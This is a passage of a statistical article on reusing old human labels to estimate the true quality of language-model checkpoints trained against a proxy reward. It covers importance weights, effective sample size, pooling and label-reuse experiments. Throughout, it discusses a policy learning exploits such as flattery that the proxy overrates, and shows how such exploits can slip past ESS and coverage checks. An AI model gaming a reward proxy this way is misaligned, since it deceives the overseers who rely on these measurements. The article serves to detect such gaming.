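| Best of 64 | 3.17 | 24 | 3 | 0.227 |
| Normal shift, d = 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.1 | 78 | 0.045 |
| Normal shift, d = 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 37 | 0.066 |
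| Normal shift, d = 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 | 0.296 |

With best-of-64, half of the new policy's answers score in the top 1.1% of the old policy's distribution. A sample of 100 old labels typically includes only one answer in that range, so a single human rating has to represent half of the new policy's answers.

Shifts with similar KL divergences can leave very different numbers of effective labels. Best-of-16 and a normal shift of 2 have similar divergences, but best-of-16 leaves six times as many effective labels because its weights can never exceed 16, while the normal weights have no upper limit. The KL divergence still limits the ESS fraction, which can never exceed exp(−KL). Changes in spread matter too. If the normal feature's variance doubled or more, ρ would be infinite. Narrowing loses far fewer labels. Cutting the variance to a quarter would leave the equivalent of 66% of the labels,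 although only 1.6% would be left if ten independent features narrowed that much.

Theory gives a rough limit on how far the policy can move before there are too few old labels to reweight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the average of ln w over the new policy's outputs, provided that ln w stays close to that average. If ln w typically varies by s around it, the number required lies between about exp(KL − s) and exp(KL + s), up to constants multiplying s. The result also holds for the self-normalised estimate.

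By this rule, estimates from 100 old labels begin to fail altogether at around 4.6 nats and estimates from 1,000 at around 6.9, so ten times as many labels extend the limit by only 2.3 nats. The estimates become too imprecise to be useful before they reach these limits. At best-of-64, for example, the rule requires only 24 labels, but 100 old labels still give a standard error of 0.23, nearly six times that of 100 fresh labels.

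### Where the ESS formula goes wrong

Suppose the policy has found an exploit, a kind of answer that the proxy overrates by 0.5 on average. Such answers made up 2% of the old policy's outputs and make up 20% of the new policy's. Other answers have a mean residual of zero, and within each group the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4. The weights are 10 for exploit answers and 0.82 for other answers, and the formula gives an ESS of 38 for 100 old labels.

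The team can also calculate the standard error directly from the weighted residuals:

standard error = √[Σ w_i² × (residual_i − weighted mean)²] / Σ w_i.

This comes to about 0.087. A hundred fresh labels would give 0.045, so the old labels are worth about 27 fresh ones. The formula overstates their value because the heavily weighted outputs also have unusual residuals. This is likely to be common when training against a proxy, because training favours the outputs that the proxy overrates.

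Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced this weakness to the formula's derivation. ESS is supposed to be the number of samples from the new distribution that would give the same variance as the weighted ones. This number depends on what is being averaged, so the same weights can be adequate for estimating one quantity but very poor for another. The formula comes from a 1992 report by Augustine Kong, and its derivation uses approximations that remove the averaged quantity, leaving a result that depends only on the weights.

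The formula also always gives a value between 1 and n, but the true ESS can be zero if the variance is infinite, or larger than n if the old policy happened to oversample the most informative outputs. In simulations with shifted normal distributions, Elvira and colleagues found that the formula overstated the true ESS in every case, and by more as the shift grew. When the distributions differed in spread instead, the formula sometimes understated it. A low ESS is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that reweighting has failed. The direct standard error is a better basis for confidence intervals, but ESS is a useful quick check because the team can calculate it before looking at any labels.

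### Long responses, clipping and summaries

The weight of a language model's response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. As Shen and colleagues explain, small differences per token multiply, so the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length. If the ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.001 (typically within about 3% of 1), the ESS fraction for a response of T tokens is 1.001^(−T). The effective sample size is then 90% of the number of labels at 100 tokens, 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000 tokens. If a training log reports KL divergence per token, the team has to multiply it by the response length before using any of the limits above.

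A small example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows the effect. If we treat a response as 100 independent yes-or-no choices, and training raises the chance of "yes" on each from 50% to 70%, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats. A typical new response has 70 yeses, but only about 1 in 25,000 old responses has that many. When Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this case with up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, wrongly suggesting that the estimate had settled. Estimated variances are unreliable here because the sample usually misses the rare outputs with enormous weights.

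Much of this variation has nothing to do with quality. A checkpoint that has begun to write "for instance" instead of "for example" will assign different probabilities to many of its responses, even though people would rate both wordings the same. The team can reduce this variation by changing the weights, but then it no longer estimates exactly the right average.

The simplest alteration is clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. In the 2%-to-20% exploit example, a cap of 5 halves the weight of exploit outputs. The true mean residual is −0.10, but the clipped estimate averages −0.056 after self-normalisation, so it overstates gold quality by 0.044 however many old labels there are. With 100 labels, clipping may still be worthwhile, because it reduces the standard error from 0.087 to 0.059 and the total error (the square root of variance plus squared bias) from 0.087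 to 0.074. With more than about 200 labels, it increases the total error. These figures are large-sample approximations, so they may be rough for 100 old labels, which would include only about two exploit outputs.

The direction of the bias matters more than its size. Clipping reduces the influence of the outputs whose probability has grown most. If training has raised their probability because the proxy overrates them, clipping makes the new checkpoint look better than it is. ESS does not reveal the problem, and in this example it rises from 38 to 70.

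Another option is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 leaves the labels unweighted, and a power of 1 corrects fully for the change in policy. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between incomplete correction and inflated variance. The best power depends on things the team doesn't know, such as how extreme the weights can get and how noisy the labels are. In the exploit example, a power of one half gives a mean residual of −0.033, a third of the true value.

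Some training methods take the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which is the same as raising the response's weight to the power 1/T. Shen and colleagues show that this introduces a length-dependent bias, because a short response and a long one with the same average ratio per token get the same weight even though their true weights can be very different. Their method multiplies a power of the weight by a factor that shrinks smoothly as the weight grows, so that no single old output can dominate a training step. That may be a good compromise for training, where the aim is a stable update, but in measurement any bias directly distorts the reported quality.

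Another approach computes weights from a summary of each output instead of its full text. The summary might record the topic, the length, the proxy score and whether the answer flatters the user. Each weight is the share of new outputs with a given summary divided by the share of old outputs with that summary. This equals the average of the full-text weights over all old outputs with that summary, so it varies less. If the mean residual depends only on what the summary records, using the summary adds no bias to the estimate. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for training classifiers, in which a neural network learns the summary from labelled data. This version had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared across six datasets. The paper's theory includes an error term for information that the learned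 summary loses.

That error can be large when the summary omits an exploit. Suppose the summary records only whether the proxy score is high. Under the old policy, 10% of outputs score high, including the 2% that use the exploit. Under the new one, 28% score high, including the 20% that use it. High-scoring outputs get a weight of 2.8, but only a fifth of those from the old policy use the exploit, so their mean residual is −0.1. The estimate for the new policy is 0.28 × (−0.1) = −0.028, when it should be −0.10. ESS is 74, about twice its value with the full weights. A team should therefore include in the summary any feature it suspects the policy is exploiting.

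### An exploit missing from the old labels

So far the old labels have contained at least a few examples of the exploit. Now suppose the old policy used it with probability 0.0001, and the new policy uses it 20% of the time. The chance that 100 old labels contain no example is 0.9999^100, or 99%. The correct weight for an exploit output is 2,000, but the sample almost certainly contains no exploit outputs to reweight.

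Every output other than the exploit has a weight of 0.8/0.9999, or about 0.8. Because these weights are all equal, ESS is 100 out of 100, the same as for fresh labels, but the labels miss a fifth of the new policy's outputs. If the proxy overrates the exploit by 0.5, the estimate of gold quality will be too high by 0.10, with a reported standard error of 0.04. Computed over the whole distribution instead of the sample, the true ESS fraction, 1/ρ, is 0.25%, which gives an ESS of about a quarter of one label.

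The KL divergence doesn't reveal the problem either. It is only 1.3 nats, less than for best-of-16, and exp(KL) is about 4. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis doesn't apply because ln w is far from concentrated: it is 7.6 for a fifth of the new outputs and −0.2 for the rest. They recommend checking instead that the largest weight is a small share of the total. With 100 equal weights, that share is 0.01, the lowest it can be, so this check also misses the problem. They also give a counterexample with the same structure, in which every output in the sample has a weight of 1/2 and the one missing output has an enormous weight.

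The average weight is the only sign in the old sample that it misses part of the new policy's probability. Importance weights average 1 over all the old policy's outputs, so an average of 0.8 means that the sample fails to represent about 20% of the new policy's probability. Self-normalisation divides the weights by their average, which hides the shortfall, so the team should record the average first. The same check can detect a large general shift, since Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that with far fewer than exp(KL) samples the average weight will probably fall well below 1.

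An average of 0.8 is harder to interpret when weights vary. With a normal shift of 1, the average of 100 weights has a standard error of about 0.13, so 0.8 could easily arise by chance. The team can get a clearer answer by calculating weights for all 10,000 stored outputs of the old checkpoint, which takes computing time but no labels. On average, one of these outputs would use the exploit. If exactly one did, the average weight would be close to 1, but ESS would be 25 out of 10,000. If none did, which has a 37% chance, the average would stay at 0.8.

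A more reliable check is to run the new outputs through the old checkpoint and calculate p/q for each. In this example, about 2,000 of the 10,000 new outputs would have a weight of 2,000, so the gap in coverage would be obvious. The average weight over the new outputs, about 400 here, also estimates ρ, so its inverse estimates the ESS fraction without relying on rare outputs appearing in the old sample. The check is less informative for long responses, because nearly every new response may have a very large weight, whether or not it contains anything the proxy misjudges.

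### Pooling several checkpoints

At checkpoint 10, the old labels come from nine different policies. Weighting each output by p/q for the checkpoint that wrote it and then averaging them all can give a higher variance than discarding some of the labels. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a good answer is worth 10 and a bad one is worth 1. The new policy picks the good answer 80% of the time, one old policy picks it 90% of the time, and another old policy picks it 20% of the time. With one logged answer from each old policy, averaging the two weighted answers gives a variance of 64.27. Discarding the answer from the 20% policy reduces the variance to 4.27.

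The balance heuristic is a better way to pool. It treats all the old labels as if a single mixed policy had written them:

w = p / (α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_J q_J),

where α_j is the share of labels from checkpoint j. An output that was rare at one old checkpoint but common at another no longer gets an enormous weight. Only the mixture has to cover the new policy's outputs, not every old policy separately. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the resulting variance is never higher than with simple pooling. In their example it is 12.43, which is better than 64.27 but still worse than dropping the dissimilar data. The team also has to calculate each labelled output's probability under every old checkpoint, so it must keep those checkpoints.

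The team can instead make a separate estimate from each checkpoint's labels and average them, weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. In the same example this gives 4.19, slightly better than dropping the dissimilar data. Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with the balance heuristic on three labelling datasets, using policies trained on different amounts of data. Separate estimates did better when the old policies were very different, and the balance heuristic did better when they were similar. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise weights each labelled source to make the combined estimate as precise as possible.

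In the running example, the value of the 900 old labels depends on how fast the policy changes. Suppose each checkpoint shifts the normal feature by 0.5 in the same direction, which gives a KL divergence of 0.125 nats per step. At checkpoint 10, the 100 labels from checkpoint 9 are then worth 78 fresh ones, those from checkpoint 8 are worth 37, those from checkpoint 7 are worth 11 and those from checkpoint 6 are worth 2. All 900 together are worth about 127. Adding them to 100 fresh labels reduces the standard error from 0.040 to 0.027. If each checkpoint shifts the feature by 1, the 900 labels are worth only 39, and if it shifts the feature by 2, they are worth 2. The decline in value accelerates with age because the KL divergence in this model grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large for labels from two checkpoints ago as for labels from the last one.

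Weighting separate estimates by their inverse variances is risky when the team has to estimate those variances from the labels. In the unseen-exploit example, the old labels all have weights of 0.8, so their weighted residuals have an apparent variance of 0.8² × 0.16, or about 0.10. The fresh labels include exploit outputs and have a variance of 0.20. Inverse-variance weighting would therefore give each old label about twice the influence of a fresh one, although only the fresh labels include the exploit.

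The balance heuristic avoids this if the pool includes some fresh labels. In *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, He and Owen (2014) recommend always drawing part of the sample from the target distribution, which here is the new policy. If a share α of the labels is fresh, the denominator of the weight is at least α × p, so no weight exceeds 1/α. They also show how to add correction terms, based on the fact that each policy's probabilities sum to 1. With the best coefficients on these terms, the variance is no higher than it would be with only the labels from any single checkpoint, including the fresh ones. The team has to estimate the coefficients, so this guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

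If the team combines 80 old labels with 20 fresh ones in the unseen-exploit example, the weight of an exploit output falls from 2,000 to 5. The fresh labels include about four exploit outputs on average, with only a 1% chance of including none. The standard error is about 0.064, compared with 0.10 for the 20 fresh labels alone. The old labels improve the estimate for the ordinary 80% of outputs, but the team still learns about the exploit almost entirely from the fresh ones.

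## What have language-model experiments found about reused and fresh labels?

The calculations so far used simple distributions and exact weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested label reuse on real model outputs and found that reweighting failed even when its ESS was high.

The experiment started with 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 with complete data. Five systems answered every prompt. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. A "clone" differed only in its random seed, and a third system differed only in its system prompt. The fourth used the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth deliberately gave unhelpful, poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano served as the judge, and GPT-5 stood in for human raters, with its scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A GPT-5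 score cost about 16 times as much as a judge score.

GPT-5 scored every answer, so Landesberg and Narayan could hide most of the scores, estimate each system's average from the rest and check the estimate against the full set. They tested 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five shares of revealed scores and 50 random seeds, for a total of 16,250 runs.

The estimators fall into three families. The first generates new answers from the system under test, scores them with the cheap judge and converts each judge score into a predicted GPT-5 score. This calibration uses a curve fitted to labelled answers from the base system. The best version also uses the answer's length, because AI judges often favour long answers. The reweighting estimators average the calibrated scores of the base system's existing answers, giving each an importance weight for the system under test. The combined estimators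 score new answers and add a weighted correction from the base system's answers.

| Method | Pairs of systems ranked correctly | Best system identified | Typical error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| New answers, calibrated judge | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |
| Old answers, raw weights | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| Old answers, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
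| New answers plus weighted old ones | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |

The typical error is a root mean square that leaves out the unhelpful system. Neither version of reweighting beat random guessing, which would rank half the pairs correctly and pick the best of five systems 20% of the time. The 95% intervals from reweighting contained the true value 98% to 99% of the time, but they were too wide to be useful.

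The calibrated judge also relied on old labels, since Landesberg and Narayan fitted its curve on the base system and reused it for the others. Its advantage therefore came from scoring fresh answers, which is cheap. With about 250 labelled answers from the base system and judge scores for every answer, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05. Labelling every answer with GPT-5 would have cost $55.

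Those labels improved the ranking only a little, since raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. They helped far more with estimating the level, where calibration cut the typical error by about 70%. Intervals from raw scores missed the true value in all 50 seeds, and intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on resampled data and adding the mean residual, as in the prediction-powered estimate, raised this rate to about 95%.

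The combined method is only a loose test of the stale-label estimator it resembles. It reweights the difference between two fits of the calibration curve, whereas the stale-label estimator reweights human residuals. Because this difference is small, the combined method had little chance of beating the calibrated judge. With raw weights, even this small correction lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs to 79%.

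### Why a high ESS did not help

The clone was the same model with the same prompt, so every weight should have been 1 and ESS should have been 100%, but the measured ESS was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan had used a hosting service to compute the probabilities of the stored answers, and they suspect mismatched tokenisation, rounding and random variation in the service. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.16 per answer would be enough to reduce ESS to 26%. In a 500-token answer, independent errors with a standard deviation of about 0.05 per token would add up to that amount.

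For the three systems that really differed from the base, the raw effective sample size (ESS) was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the nearly 5,000 old answers, or about 20 to 35 answers.

To stabilise the weights, Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with versions that depend only on the judge score and either rise or fall steadily with it. They blended these versions with equal weights in the proportions that gave the lowest variance. ESS rose to 95% for the changed system prompt, 82% for the larger model and 85% for the unhelpful system, but the rankings stayed close to random.

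A high ESS limits how much the weights can change an estimate. For any set of n weights,

|weighted mean − unweighted mean| ≤ standard deviation × √(n/ESS − 1).

At an ESS of 95%, the weights can move an average by at most 0.22 standard deviations, so the stabilised estimates had to stay fairly close to the base system's average, whichever system they were meant to describe. This probably explains why their typical error was small but their rankings were useless. Every system except the unhelpful one had a quality of around 0.75, so the base average was a good estimate for each of them but gave no way to rank them.

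Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, prove a related result for weights raised to a power a between 0 and 1. These are exactly the right weights for a different policy, whose probabilities are proportional to (new probability)^a × (old probability)^(1 − a). In the normal-shift example with d = 2, the full weights leave an ESS of about 2%. Raising the weights to the power 0.24 increases the ESS to 80%, but both the ESS and the estimate then apply to a policy that has moved only 24% of the way from old to new.

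Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage for the failure. Consider a group of outputs that makes up a share α of what the new policy writes and a share β of what the old one wrote. Out of n old outputs, only about βn belong to the group, and they have to represent a share α of the new policy. With correct weights, this sets a minimum error:

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²).

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the labels for any output in the group, and χ² measures how uneven the weights are within the group. In the unseen-exploit example, the exploit has α = 0.2 and β = 0.0001, so α/√β is 20. With 100 old labels and σ = 0.4, the standard error must be at least 0.8, although the estimate from the sample was 0.04.

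A team can't apply the bound to an exploit it doesn't know about, so Landesberg and Narayan define a group that exists for any new policy. They compute each answer's average log-probability per token under the new policy and set a cut-off that 90% of the new policy's own answers pass. The share of old answers that pass it is the target-typicality coverage, or TTC. TTC was 80% for the clone, 49% for the changed prompt, 26% for the unhelpful system and 19% for the larger model. They advise against relying on reweighted old outputs when TTC is below 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 answers.

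Low TTC explains only part of the failure. Since α is fixed at 0.9, even a TTC of 19% makes α/√β only 2.1. The paper reports that the bound inflates standard errors by factors of 24 to 61 for the three changed systems. If those factors multiply both terms of the bound, most of the loss comes from uneven weights, which raw ESS already measures. The changed prompt had the best coverage of the three but the largest overall inflation factor. Faulty probabilities also make weights uneven, and Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate this effect from poor coverage.

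TTC would also miss the unseen exploit. Nearly all the old outputs in that example are ordinary and still typical of the new policy, so TTC would be at least 87%, well above the threshold.

### When the judge's errors changed

The calibrated judge needed no importance weights, but its average error had to stay the same across systems. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with GPT-5 scores for each system's own answers. The same check can be used to decide when to buy labels. The mean residual was consistent with zero for the clone, the changed prompt and the larger model, but it was −0.31 for the unhelpful system. A curve learned from ordinary answers scored confusing ones far too high, so the system's estimated level was badly wrong, though it still ranked last. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 on average, so a judge closely related to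 the model being trained is worth checking in the same way.

A change in quality can also make calibration fail. In another experiment, on 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of labelled pairs in which the first answer won, while keeping that share at 51% in the test data. The estimate's bias was −0.14 when the labelled share was 30% and +0.14 when it was 70%.

The running example shows how this happens. Its yes/no judge matches people on 80% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones. Suppose people accept 30% of an old checkpoint's outputs. Then 63% of the outputs the judge passes are good, as are 10% of those it fails. At a later checkpoint with an acceptance rate of 51%, the judge passes 50.6% of outputs. The old calibration estimates the acceptance rate as 0.506 × 0.63 + 0.494 × 0.10, or about 0.37, which is 0.14 too low.

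The Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced in 1978, carries the judge's error rates forward instead:

acceptance rate = (share passed − share of bad outputs passed) / (share of good outputs passed − share of bad outputs passed).

Here it gives (0.506 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.51, the correct answer. In the experiment, its average bias stayed below 0.007. When the mix of labels had not changed, it was less precise than calibration, with a typical error of 0.032 compared with 0.009. It also assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, but a policy that learns to exploit the judge will raise the share of bad outputs that pass.

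These results may not carry over directly to a training run. Successive checkpoints can be much more alike than the five systems, which used different models and prompts, and that similarity would favour reweighting. The experiment also favoured the calibrated judge, because none of the systems had trained against it and so learned to exploit it. GPT-5 scored each answer only once, with some randomness. It comes from the same company as the judge and may share some of its biases, which would make the judge look more reliable than a comparison with human labels would. Landesberg and Narayan maintain the software for the method they recommend, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

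### Using old labels to retrain the reward model

Old labels have done better in experiments that aimed to improve the reward model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) collected preferences on 278,496 pairs of answers from the starting model, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller reward model on these pairs and optimised a language model against it. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the same pairs without collecting new labels, weighting each pair by how likely its two answers were under the current policy.

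When summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. Both figures are averages over three seeds. Three other models improved by 9 to 28 points on the same task, and two chatbot models improved by about 3 points, with one seed each. The win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1-nano was the source of preferences.

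Importance weighting probably did not produce these gains, because the weights were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues divided each pair's new probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. Weights therefore could not exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that had become e^100 times less likely still had a weight of about 0.90.

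Full importance weights would not have worked over such large shifts. One of their plots extends to 80 nats from the starting policy, and each label covers two answers, so the divergence for a pair is twice that, or 160 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule puts the required sample size at roughly exp(KL), so 278,496 pairs are enough for a divergence of only about 12.5 nats.

Another change accounts for much of the improvement. Training penalized the model for moving away from a reference policy, and at each retraining Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest policy, which let the model move further. In a comparison with one seed, standard training won 59.6% of the time, standard training with the new reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. None of the comparisons retrained the reward model with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the last four points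 came from the weighting. A toy problem with two-dimensional actions supports the principle more clearly. With the full weights, training came close to the best possible policy, while the standard method stalled.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of using old labels as new ones arrive. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model. In the main comparison, they then reset the language model to its original version and optimised it against the new reward model. By the fourth round, one version of the experiment trained the reward model on all 4,000 labels, another on only the latest 1,000, and another on 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Each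 version had eight seeds, except the one with only the latest labels, which had four.

All three versions did much better than a single round, whose gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. Pooling all the labels worked best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample of 1,000 was only slightly better than the latest 1,000, so pooling seems to have helped mostly by providing four times as many labels. A team with a fixed budget still has good reason to pool, since it has already paid for the old labels. The restarts may also have made old labels more useful than they would be in a continuous run, because each time the model started again from its original version, it probably produced kinds of answers that the gold model had labelled in earlier rounds.

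Neither study used old labels to estimate a checkpoint's gold quality, which is a harder job for them. Both trained reward models on comparisons, with the standard Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

The fit and the direction in which the language model is pushed depend only on differences between scores. Adding 0.29 to every score therefore changes neither, but it raises the estimated gold quality by 0.29. Wolf and colleagues standardised the proxy and gold scores before comparing their distributions, so their comparison could not detect a constant error either.

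Unlike the weighted mean residual, a reward model can also generalise. If old labels show that people dislike flattery, the model may learn to score flattering answers lower even when they are written in a style that no earlier checkpoint used.

Weights that are wrong for measurement can also work for training. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained two language models on mathematics using answers generated by a policy 32 updates old, and flattened the weights to reach a target ESS. Average accuracy over three seeds was 2.1 points higher than with the best competing method for one model and 2.3 points higher for the other.

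### Measured ESS between nearby policies

Asynchronous reinforcement learning provides some of the best evidence on how quickly importance weights degrade. To save time, these systems keep generating answers while the model trains, so each answer comes from a policy a few updates out of date. Developers monitor effective sample size (ESS) because training can become unstable when a few answers dominate an update.

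In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured ESS with no delay. It was 100% of the batch for mathematics and arithmetic puzzles, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, but 55% for a tool-use task with answers of up to 12,288 tokens. They attributed the lower figure to finite samples and differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. At that rate, 100 old labels would be worth 55 fresh ones even before the policy had changed. If a team recomputes both probabilities with the same software, an unchanged policy will have weights of exactly 1, but those weights won't correct for any difference between that software and the software that generated the answers.

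Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with answers up to 10 updates old. ESS declined and then collapsed, and soon afterwards the KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. The same happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a delay of up to 12 updates, although for that test they deliberately used older hardware with larger rounding differences.

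ESS depends on more than the number of updates. The paper's remedy computes each update with less noise and lowers the learning rate when ESS falls. With the same maximum delay of 10 updates, ESS stayed high and final accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 72.0% without a delay. Smaller updates keep the old and new policies closer together, so the old answers remain usable for longer.

The age of the oldest text is also a poor guide to effective sample size (ESS). In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a system that updates the generating model in the middle of an answer, so the first tokens may come from a fairly old policy while later ones come from newer versions. The maximum delay was longer than in a conventional setup that makes eight updates on each collection of answers, but ESS was similar.

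Checkpoints in a training run are usually much further apart than this. The competition-mathematics runs lasted 400 updates and Piché and colleagues' runs lasted 1,000, so ten evenly spaced checkpoints would be 40 or 100 updates apart. Unless the updates are very small, reusing labels with full-response weights across gaps that long will probably leave few effective labels, even between neighbouring checkpoints.

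## How much bias do stale labels add, and when is it worth accepting?

Full importance weights may leave few effective labels even between neighbouring checkpoints, so a team may prefer to pool old labels without weights. It adds the mean residual over the last k checkpoints to the current checkpoint's mean proxy score. With 100 labels per checkpoint, a window of four checkpoints supplies 400 residuals instead of 100, and the team needs no output probabilities. The resulting estimate is biased by the difference between the window's average residual and the current checkpoint's.

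### Why old residuals stop being accurate

The mean residual can change because the model writes different outputs, the proxy scores outputs differently, or people rate them differently, and each cause has its own remedy.

When training changes the model's outputs, each old label is still a correct rating of the output it was given to, but the mix of outputs has changed, for example towards flattering answers that the proxy overrates. Importance weights can correct for this change, but pooling old and new labels without weights leaves the estimate biased.

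If the team retrains the proxy, the stored residuals are still based on the old version's scores. If the new version scores the same outputs 0.05 lower on average, the old residuals are 0.05 too low, and so is the estimate of gold quality. The team can fix this without buying labels by rescoring the stored outputs with the new proxy, leaving out any whose labels helped to train it. Rescoring a fixed set of outputs at every checkpoint also shows whether a provider has changed an AI judge without notice, because the text stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a test that uses human labels to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it rates.

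A change in the raters or their instructions is harder to repair, because reweighting can't correct for it. An experiment in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) isolated this problem by abruptly changing the correct labels while the model's predictions stayed the same. A method that kept its full history collected no new labels, and its accuracy late in the run fell from 72% to 23%. Discounting old counts by a factor of 0.9 brought accuracy back to 68%.

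The team can also have current raters re-rate some old outputs, then add the average change in rating to all the old labels. But this correction is noisy. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, re-rating 50 outputs gives a standard error of 0.057, which is larger than the standard error from 100 fresh labels.

Discounting labels by age doesn't always help. In a small test on wine data, *ANML* (2026) found that giving older samples less weight cut one classifier's error from 14.4% to 12.6% when some old labels had become wrong. When only the inputs had drifted, the same discount worsened performance by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. A classifier can learn a valid rule from inputs that have shifted, so the old data were still useful. A mean residual, however, depends directly on the mix of outputs, so discounting old labels can help whether the labels or only the inputs have changed.

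### How long should the window be?

Suppose the mean residual moves by Δ at every checkpoint, always in the same direction. The labels in a window of k checkpoints are on average (k − 1)/2 checkpoints old, so the bias is Δ(k − 1)/2. The variance falls as the window grows. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which with 100 labels per checkpoint and a residual standard deviation of 0.4 comes to

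mean squared error = (Δ(k − 1)/2)² + 0.16/(100k).

The table gives its square root, ignoring the tiny error in the mean proxy score.

| Checkpoints in the window | No drift | Drift of 0.01 | Drift of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.136 |

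At a drift of 0.01 the best window is four checkpoints, narrowly ahead of three. Its error of 0.025 would take 256 fresh labels to match. At a drift of 0.03 the best window is two, and four is already worse than using fresh labels alone. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best window for any drift, with n labels per checkpoint:

k²(k − 1) = 2σ²/(nΔ²).

For long windows, the best k is therefore roughly proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if drift is eight times as fast, the best window is about a quarter as long.

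A window of two beats fresh labels alone as long as the drift is below 0.057 per checkpoint. For windows of three and four, the limits are 0.033 and 0.023. The team can't easily check whether the drift is within these limits, because 0.057 is also the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' mean residuals. A test at the 5% level would detect a drift of that size only 17% of the time.

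The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the bias. With a window of five and a drift of 0.03, the standard error is 0.018 and the 95% interval is ±0.035, compared with ±0.078 for fresh labels. But the interval's centre is off from the true value by 0.06 on average, so the interval contains it only 8% of the time. Even the best window for a drift of 0.01 gives intervals that contain the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%. A team that can put an upper bound on the drift can add the largest possible bias to each side of the interval. For a window of four and a drift of at most 0.01, this gives ±0.054, which is still narrower than the interval from fresh labels.

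Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint helps measure change but makes pooling less useful. If residuals on the same prompt have correlation r, the variance of the window's average is (σ²/n) × [r + (1 − r)/k]. With r = 0.5 and a drift of 0.01, the lowest error is 0.034 instead of 0.025. At a drift of 0.03, it is 0.038, hardly better than using fresh labels alone.

Pooling also delays warnings of a decline. If the mean residual suddenly falls by 0.10, the average over a window of four checkpoints falls by only 0.025 at the first checkpoint and takes three more to fall by the full amount. A team that pools labels to estimate quality should therefore check the fresh residuals separately for a decline.

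### Choosing the window from the data

The formula needs the drift, which the team doesn't know. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method that chooses the window without it. Their starting point is a bound on the error of a k-period average:

error ≤ largest difference between the current mean and any mean in the window + sampling error.

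The team can calculate a window's sampling error from the spread and number of its labels, but the window's bias depends on the unknown drift. To estimate the bias, the method compares each window with every shorter one. Short windows are noisy but contain only recent data, so a long window whose average is far from theirs is probably biased. For each pair, the method takes the difference between the two averages and subtracts both sampling errors, treating negative results as zero. The largest result is the estimated bias of the longer window. The method then selects the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and sampling error.

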